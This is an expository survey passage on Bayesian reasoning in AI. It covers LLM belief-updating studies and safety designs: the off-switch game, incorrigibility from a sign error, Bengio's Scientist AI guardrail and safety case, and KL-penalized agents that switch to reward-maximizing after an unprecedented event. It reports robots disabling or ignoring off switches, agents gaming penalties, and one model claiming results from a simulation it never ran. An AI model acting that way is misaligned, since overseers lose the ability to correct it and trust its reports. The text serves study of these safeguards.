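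The framework's main convergence theorem assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent gives some probability to the true universe, including itself. Agents that meet this condition converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always defects may never learn how its copy responds to cooperation. The framework uses reflective oracles to show that universal agents can have a grain of truth, so it also needs unbounded computation. Its developers see it as a possible model for current AI systems that predict actions and percepts together, but a trained network doesn't automatically meet the theorem's assumptions.

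### Which copy, and what time?

An embedded agent may know everything about its world except its own place in it. Philosophers use the term "self-locating" for beliefs about one's own place, such as "it is now noon" or "I am the second copy". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), a professor is certain at 11:30 that it is not now noon. At noon she should give up that certainty, but conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. A machine with an unbroken log can often avoid the problem by using statements whose truth doesn't change, such as "the clock showed 12:00 at step 4,000".

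This doesn't help a machine whose operators erase its memory or run it twice with identical records. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) discusses a person in this position. Researchers put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. The problem is to determine what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

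Elga answers 1/3, treating the three possible wakings as equally probable. Others answer 1/2, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once and so seems to have learned nothing about the coin. Conditionalizing her Sunday credences can't settle the question, because she was certain then that it was Sunday. "It is Monday" and "it is Tuesday" both had a credence of zero, which conditionalization can't raise. She needs another rule to assign credences to the wakings, and philosophers disagree about what it should be. Schwarz treats her Sunday state of belief as splitting in two if the coin lands tails, and says that every account of such splitting he knows of leads to 1/2.

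A designer may be able to choose the machine's bets without settling this dispute. In 100 runs of the experiment, about 50 wakings follow heads and 100 follow tails. If the machine bets at every waking, a ticket that pays $1 on heads breaks even at about 33 cents. If it bets once per run, the break-even price is 50 cents.

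## Do large language models update their beliefs as Bayesians would?

Nobody can run AIXI or consult a reflective oracle. The general-purpose AI systems that people do use are mostly large language models (LLMs), neural networks that first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Many researchers have argued that this training should make LLMs behave like Bayesians. In recent tests, the best models of 2026 came close to the exact posterior on problems that state every number, but they did less well when they had to judge for themselves how strong the evidence was.

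### Why training might produce Bayesian predictions

Suppose a network learns from 1,000 unlabelled weather logs. Half come from a valley where it rains on 80% of days, and half from a desert town where it rains on 20%, with each day independent of the last. "Rain, rain" begins 320 of the valley logs and 20 of the desert logs. The third day is rainy in 260 of these 340 logs. Training uses the same −log q penalty as for a prior-data fitted network. The network's average penalty after "rain, rain" is lowest if it gives "rain" a probability of 260/340, or about 0.765.

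A Bayesian who knew about both places would give the same answer. After two rainy days, the credence that the place is the valley is 320/340, or about 0.941, so the probability of rain on the third day is 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2 ≈ 0.765. The network can reach this number without labels for the two places, perhaps just by counting rainy days. An LLM's prior is whatever mixture of sources is in its training text, not something a person writes.

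LLMs can also learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a Bayesian account of this ability, which a survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits as the first of its kind. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a network predicts the text better if it infers them. It can infer what the examples in a prompt have in common in the same way. Xie and colleagues also trained networks on a small artificial dataset, and in-context learning appeared. However, the order of the examples affected the results, and the networks sometimes did better with no examples.

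The argument from training supports only the claim that a network approximates the posterior prediction on text like its training text. It doesn't show that the network's answers to different questions form a coherent set of credences, or that it reasons well about evidence described in words. People wrote most of the training text, and the network learns to predict their mistakes too. A network that perfectly predicted what Gigerenzer's gynaecologists would write would usually overstate the chance of cancer after a positive test, as most of them did before he taught them to work with counts of patients. Developers also train LLMs to follow instructions and solve problems, and the argument about average penalties doesn't cover that stage.

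### Four tests

Researchers can test for Bayesian behaviour without looking inside a model. The weather logs illustrate the main tests:

- Data are exchangeable if their order carries no information. A Bayesian's answer then doesn't depend on the order, so "rain, dry" and "dry, rain" should lead to the same forecast.
- Present credence should equal the average credence expected later, which is called the martingale property. After two rainy days the forecast is 0.765. It will rise to 0.791 if the third day is rainy and fall to 0.680 if it is dry, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.765.
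- Probabilities should be additive. The direct forecast of rain should equal the forecast for each place times the credence in that place, added together.
- Evidence should change the odds by the likelihood ratio. Rain is four times as probable in the valley as in the desert, so each rainy day should multiply the odds of the valley by four.

### Related questions in separate conversations

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested additivity on seven recent models. For each problem, Potash gave the model a few records, such as a news source's past reports, and asked for several probabilities in separate conversations. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that the source is careful, 0.9 that the source's latest claim is true if the source is careful, and 0.5 that the claim is true if the source is careless. The model's direct answer for the claim should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5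 = 0.78.

The table gives the average gap between the direct answer and this sum, in log-odds. For probabilities near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The persistent gap is an estimate of the gap that remains after allowing for the effects of rewording the question. It can be larger than the average gap because it gives more weight to big errors.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error against the true probability |
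|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were consistent to within 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but most of GLM's came from rewording, so averaging its answers over several wordings would reduce it. Most of Gemini's gap was persistent, meaning that averaging would not remove it. Every model was nearly additive on basic calculation problems that stated all the probabilities. Stating them wasn't always enough, since DeepSeek's persistent gap was larger on problems that gave every number than on those that didn't. The largest gaps came from claims with several linked parts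 and evidence given only in phrases such as "usually", where Haiku's average gap was 0.80.

The last column shows that even the most consistent models were much less accurate than they were coherent. But within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, so a user could spot some unreliable answers without knowing the right ones.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in models' answers to forecasting questions. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 that a film's review score will be at least 95%, and in another conversation gives 0.25 that it will be at least 90%. A bookmaker who sells the model a ticket on 95% or more for 30 cents, and buys one from it on 90% or more for 25 cents, gains at least 5 cents whatever the score. When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, they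 could construct a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule they tested. When they asked all the related questions in one conversation, they could do so in 3 of 30 cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Even a small mismatch allows a Dutch book, so models could often be open to one even if their mismatches were as small as those of Potash's best models. The good results in a single conversation are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can read its earlier answers and make the later ones consistent with them.

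Earlier models had similar problems. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that LLMs' judgements often broke the rules of probability in the same ways as people's. When they repeated a question about an event, the answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. One explanation of the human pattern is that people estimate a probability from a few imagined cases. Zhu and Griffiths suggest a similar explanation for LLMs, in which the underlying inference is Bayesian but the answers are incoherent.

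### How far evidence moves an answer

The simplest test of updating is to give a model all the numbers it needs to calculate the posterior. Filbry and colleagues invented eight classes of protein, told the model the prior and the exact probabilities of each experimental result, and revealed up to six results. They compared its answer with the exact posterior. Five open-weight models all did badly when they had to answer immediately. After the last result, the probability they gave the correct class was, on average, over 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments.

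The three newer models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 families, could also reason in writing before answering. When they did, they came very close to the exact posterior, and most of their remaining errors were in arithmetic. A harder version of the task had no formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but reported results from one it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote and ran a simulation and did as well as the ideal Bayesian.

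The newest models may be even better at such calculations. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that the answers of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the exact posterior in at least 2,970 of 2,976 cases in three of its four test conditions.

Real evidence seldom comes with stated likelihoods. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested models on biological hypotheses, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. Each model saw up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and gave a probability for the hypothesis after each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one in about three out of four pairs, but their accuracy scores were not significantly better than the score from always answering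 0.5.

This was partly a fault in their priors, since half of the hypotheses were true and the models' probabilities were too low on average. Telling them to start from 0.5 helped a little but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses. Igoe and colleagues therefore also compared how much a model changed its odds with how much the frequency of true hypotheses justified, a measure that doesn't depend on the starting credence. If an update multiplies the odds by 10, the justified factor is 10^β, and β is 1 for a well-calibrated reasoner. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B had a β of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning, so when it multiplied the odds by 10, it should have raised them by only about 35%. The values for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were higher but still below 1, so they overreacted too.

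In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at estimating hidden quantities as evidence accumulated, but this didn't reliably improve their forecasts of outcomes that depend on those quantities.

### A credence and the evidence behind it

Wang objected that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A Bayesian answered that the whole distribution does. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs keep track of anything similar in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts, followed by 16 new tosses. They used the change in the answer to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. For a Bayesian, the old evidence is worth 64 new tosses in either form.

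A Bayesian with a uniform prior who sees 48 heads in 64 tosses estimates the probability of heads at 49/66, or about 0.74. If only 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the estimate should fall to 53/82, or about 0.65. It would fall to about 0.53 if the first 64 tosses were given the weight of only 20, and only to about 0.70 if they were given the weight of 151.

Nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters treated the record as equivalent to between 20 and 53 tosses, and the summary as equivalent to between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both roughly the right weight.

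Li and colleagues suggest that the open models keep no count of their evidence and make a new estimate from the text each time. Two further results support this. When three of these models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the counts, and the 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form. If they miscounted, their answers followed the wrong count. In another test, Li and colleagues changed a model's answer by directly altering its internal activity, which leaves no text to reread. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses removed at least three quarters of this effect, but less than 60% of the effect of a real record. Replacing old records with summaries to save memory could therefore make a system too easy or too hard to persuade.

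The experiment also shows that a model's text predictions can differ from the credences it states. When Llama-3.1-8B continued a record of 64 tosses, its probability for heads rose by about 0.74 points for each one-point rise in the share of heads. When Li and colleagues asked it how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, its answer rose by only 0.02. This difference was much smaller in the larger models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a related difference in games with hidden information. Early in a game, the beliefs researchers read from a model's internal activity followed Bayes' theorem more closely than the beliefs it stated. Both became less Bayesian as the game went on.

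### Order and drift

The order of evidence still affects many models. In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the probability of a conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Order affected every model tested, even when they were instructed to update as Bayesians.

Even small effects of example order break the rule, so Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure how much they worsen a model's predictions. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with the examples in one order and 0.6 in the other. Its average log loss is 0.444 bits. Averaging the two probabilities first gives 0.75 and a loss of 0.415 bits, so dependence on order adds about 0.03 bits. A model's average over all orders could therefore be nearly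 Bayesian even if its answer for each order isn't. A single query doesn't give that average, but a user can approximate it by shuffling the examples, asking several times and averaging the probabilities.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 satisfy the martingale property. They had the models continue sequences such as coin tosses. The tosses a model generates contain no new information about the coin, so on average its forecast for a later toss should equal its forecast for the next one. The models violated this condition, and Falck and colleagues concluded that the models' in-context learning is not Bayesian in general.

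In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) thought these tasks too artificial and used ordinary multiple-choice questions instead. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the model with five answers from separate conversations removed most of the drift. A stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, so the later answers may still violate it.

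The property also applies to a reasoner that only thinks, as in Demski's account of logical induction. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) examined six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, as they reasoned step by step about forecasts, moral and political opinions, and submissions to a scientific conference. GPT-4o rated the credence expressed at each step. In 51 of 54 set-ups, a higher starting credence predicted a more positive change, so reasoning tended to strengthen the models' initial opinions. For the opinion questions, the average score was about 0.10, which means that a claim starting at 0.8 gained about 0.05 more credence at each step than one starting at 0.3.

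Random errors in the starting ratings can't explain this, because they would push the score below zero. The pattern could come from a rater that mistakes longer arguments for more confident ones. Two human raters agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, but each rated only about 20 problems. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and He and colleagues did not systematically study newer models trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

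### Which prior does a network learn?

The claim about posterior prediction is hard to test directly on an LLM, because calculating the exact answer would require a list of the sources of its training text, which nobody has. Coin tosses allow a partial test. A 2025 study by Ritwik Gupta and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that LLMs start with a biased prior about coins but can follow Bayesian updating when they see many tosses.

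When researchers train small networks on tasks they design themselves, they can calculate the exact Bayesian answer. They have done this with prior-data fitted networks and with networks trained on data from universal machines. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft et al., 2025) found that networks move between two Bayesian strategies. A memorizing predictor considers only the tasks in its training data, while a generalizing predictor has a continuous prior over all tasks of that kind. Which one a network resembles depends on how varied its training tasks were and how long it trained.

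The difference between memorizing and generalizing matters when a network is used in an unfamiliar setting. Suppose it rains on 60 of the first 100 days at a new weather station. A predictor that memorized the valley and the desert assigns nearly all its probability to the valley and predicts rain with probability 0.80. A generalizing predictor with a uniform prior gives 61/102, or about 0.60. Both conditionalize correctly, but the memorizing predictor is misspecified. So even if an LLM approximates a posterior prediction, its answers about an unfamiliar domain may be wrong.

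### Teaching a model to update

If ordinary training doesn't teach LLMs to update well, developers can train them to do so. In 2025, Linlu Qiu and colleagues proposed Bayesian teaching, in which an LLM learns to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian. They had found, according to He and colleagues, that LLMs didn't update as Bayes' theorem requires when learning a user's preferences over several rounds of conversation.

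The Bayesian teacher will sometimes be wrong, especially in the first rounds, when it has little evidence. But its guesses show how much a model should update its beliefs after each choice. If a user picks a cheap, slow flight once, the teacher assigns more probability to a preference for cheap flights without ruling out that the user usually prefers fast ones. Training a model only on the user's real preference would give it the right answer without showing how much of that answer the evidence supported. To build the teacher, though, a person has to specify the possible preferences and a prior over them.

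Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B without a Bayesian teacher, on tens of thousands of biological hypotheses. They scored its answers with a rule that gives the best average score when the stated probability matches the true chance. This raised β from 0.13 to 0.89 when the model answered without reasoning, so its updates were close to the right size. They work for Edison Scientific, which developed the trained model, and they tested it on the same kinds of problem it had trained on. When they trained another version on two of the three areas of biology and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

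Better credences also didn't automatically lead to better decisions. When Igoe and colleagues asked the trained model directly which experiment to run next, it did no better than other models. When a separate program instead used the model's credences to calculate the expected information from each option, the model gained about two and a half times as much information from its first experiment as the best of the other models.

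The version with the most accurate forecasts gave its probabilities through a numerical output instead of in words. Its β was 0.41, so its updates were more than twice as large as the evidence justified. It also gave more weight to the evidence it received first.

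## Does Bayesian uncertainty make an AI system safer?

Some safety researchers want to use an AI system's uncertainty to make it cautious. In one design, an agent is unsure what people want and so has a reason to let them correct it. In another, a system with no goals of its own estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, and a separate program blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

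### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off (which has a utility of 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

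Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to its being worth −10. The person knows which is true. The expected values are

act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switch off: 0

wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 by waiting, because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The same reasoning applied to the bet on a digit of π, where it was better to find out the answer before buying the ticket.

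The gain from waiting depends on how closely the person's choice is related to the action's worth. If a coin toss decided whether to switch the robot off, waiting would be worth 1 and acting would be worth 2, so the robot should act at once. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4.

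### How the incentive disappears

The robot may become less uncertain as it learns more about the person. Suppose it becomes 99% sure that the action is good. Acting is now worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so an error rate of just 1% cancels the gain from waiting. If the robot is certain, it gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect judge, and any chance of human error makes acting better. Acting without waiting is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is wrongly certain would also have no reason to wait.

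They mention another gap in the argument, which is that the person is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

Designers can't fix this by keeping the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. More uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

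The prior over goals may also exclude the true one. Suppose the action is worth −10, but the robot's prior allows only +5 or +10. The robot also knows that people press the switch by mistake 1% of the time. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot concludes that this is one of those mistakes, because pressing the switch is wrong under both of its hypotheses.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can make a system ignore human advice. The system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system use 2 + 52θ instead. It then expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever it learns about θ, so it takes that action even when advised to choose the safe one. The error occurs and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, and the person then loses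 50. The resulting average loss of 2.5 is more than the person can gain from all the other cases. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it, because the faulty system values shutting down at 0, which is less than it expects from the risky action.

If the designers instead hard-code the system to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty system may still find a way around the point where the switch takes effect. Rewarding the system for being shut down causes other problems. A large reward leads even a working system to shut itself down. If the reward exactly replaces what the system loses by being shut down, it will still avoid the switch when doing so brings even a trivial benefit.

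Carey concludes that theorems about uncertain agents cannot replace a working shutdown button, and would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small, verified module over one that depends on the whole prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider uncertainty about goals a promising direction and leave misspecification to later work. A designer could combine the two approaches by giving an uncertain robot a hard-coded switch. A later paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), supports part of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' argument. It finds that if the person is not fully rational, a robot must be uncertain to have any reason to leave its switch alone, though uncertainty may not be enough.

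### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system without goals. It would help researchers understand the world, and it could also serve as a guardrail by checking the actions that other AI agents propose. It is meant to answer questions with a Bayesian average over many explanations of the evidence.

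An average can hide a serious risk. Suppose an agent proposes restarting a pump in the factory, and the guardrail has three theories about the state of the pipes.

| Theory | Credence | Probability that restarting the pump bursts a pipe |
|---|---|---|
| The pipes are sound | 0.70 | 1% |
| The pipes are worn | 0.25 | 5% |
| A valve is blocked | 0.05 | 60% |

The average probability of a burst is about 5%. If the limit is 10%, the guardrail allows the restart, although the true probability may be 60%.

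*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote could overrule that member, but if the committee adopts its most pessimistic member's estimate, the true probability of harm can't be higher. To keep far-fetched theories from blocking every action, the guardrail ranks the theories by credence and keeps a theory only if its credence is at least α times the total credence of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.1, it drops the blocked-valve theory and estimates the risk at 5%. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three theories and estimates 60%.

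If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops that theory, so its estimate is never too low. The proof relies on the fact that 1 divided by the credence in the true theory does not rise on average as evidence comes in. It therefore has at most one chance in 20 of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so with at least 95% probability the credence in the true theory never falls below a twentieth of its prior. The guarantee holds even if the observations depend on one another or on the agent's actions.

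The drawback is that the guarantee makes the system cautious. If the true theory has a prior of one in a thousand, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below one in 20,000, so a theory with a credence of one in 20,000 can block an action. Designers also don't know the true theory's prior, because they don't know which theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent with ten levers that pay different rewards. A reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent caused few explosions but earned little. With a high α, it rejected few actions, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions. With an α in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average. Limiting the risk of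 each action doesn't limit the total risk. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one is 93%.

The guarantee also requires the true theory to be in the hypothesis class. If the real danger is a cracked weld and no theory in the class includes welds, all three estimates could be far too low. Bengio and colleagues suggest that bounds based on partial explanations, like people's accounts of what might go wrong, could avoid needing one complete and correct theory. They leave this as an open problem, along with how to find the relevant theories quickly and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in a guardrail that only approximates the posterior.

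### LawZero's safety case

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that it had $30 million in funding and more than a dozen researchers. Bengio said LawZero would first demonstrate the method, then try to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund a full-sized version, because a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. By January 2026 he was "very convinced" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

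In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). If an article in the training text states that a drug works, the system records only that the author wrote this. Whether the drug works is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability as part of explaining why the author wrote the article. The predictor is meant to say what is probably true instead of what a person would say. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. Otherwise, training could favour a predictor whose forecasts come true because they influence events.

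The safety case then asks how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor anyway, meaning one that would cause some specified harm even with a guardrail in place. The main theorem is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If we sort all the possible untrained predictors into groups by how far their answers are from the posterior, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

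The theorem follows from these definitions in a few lines, so the safety case depends on whether R and C are small, and nobody can calculate either. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1% and they were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors may well not be independent, since a predictor that fails to recognize one kind of manipulation could make all 10,000 for the same reason. According to the safety case, errors this broad would usually move the predictor to a group further from the posterior. But R is the largest share in any group, so this helps only if dangerous predictors are rare in that group too.

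The safety case acknowledges much of this. Testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. The theorem measures danger using the posterior's estimates, so it doesn't cover hazards that the posterior underestimates. Misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor are outside its scope, and tests of the main assumptions are still to come. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, dated 10 November 2026, describes the system as still being built.

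Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Bengio, summarizes the wider debate. Supporters say that the new design wouldn't have to cost more than current ones, that developers could build it in stages, and that it might be more capable as well as more honest. Critics doubt that it would be as technically solid in practice as it sounds, and think it may arrive too late to matter because other companies' systems are advancing so quickly. Another objection was that customers want agents, not predictors. Bengio now believes that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, but the theorem published in July doesn't establish this.

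### Keeping an agent close to trusted behaviour

Developers already turn predictors into agents by training a language model to imitate human text, then training it further to earn rewards. The further training includes a penalty, usually based on the KL divergence, for moving too far from the original model. If the original model imitates people who would never do something terrible, the penalty seems to offer some protection.

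*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why penalizing an agent for departing from the original model can fail when that model is a Bayesian imitator. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, but the imitator hasn't seen enough to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure, only 0.0145 bits from the people. Yet an agent can take the action every time it faces this choice, with a penalty of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, each time.

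Their theorem extends this to an agent's whole future, using an imitator with a universal prior. Suppose the imitator has learned from years of pre-2031 records of how people run the factory. For every hypothesis about these people, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until 2031 and then predicts whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the records equally well, as "green" and "grue" fit the emeralds. If the second takes 20 extra bits of code, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's credence however many records there are. When 2031 arrives, the agent can switch to maximizing reward and incur a one-time penalty of about 20 bits. Any simple event that has never happened before could replace the date. As data accumulates, some of these events stop being unprecedented, but so slowly that the developers can hardly ever relax the limit on the penalty.

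This is dangerous only if earning the most reward would harm people, for example because the agent could earn it by seizing control of its reward. Cohen and colleagues consider that plausible for a sufficiently capable agent.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral, in which an agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive a student's replies sounded. They limited the agent's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The agent learned to say nothing much of the time, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence used most of the allowed divergence early on, and staying silent then added little. A 10-nat limit lets an agent always do something that the original model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations,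 and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

The experiment supports only part of the theory, because Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator and the agent's failure, silence, is harmless. But the experiment shows that an agent can find simple behaviour that its imitator hasn't ruled out, and then keep repeating it.

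The proposed repair, a pessimistic imitator, uses the same set of credible theories as the harm bound. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any theory in the set gives that action. If one theory gives "open the valve" 0.7 and "wait" 0.3, and another gives each 0.5, the imitator opens the valve with probability 0.5 and waits with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks a person for help. These requests become rarer over time. If the true theory of the trusted people is in the set, an action they would never take gets a probability of zero, and the agent can't take it under any finite penalty.

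This agent would need people available, and staying close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses human abilities. Nobody knows how to run the pessimistic imitator efficiently either. A group of separately trained networks might be used in place of the set of theories, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.
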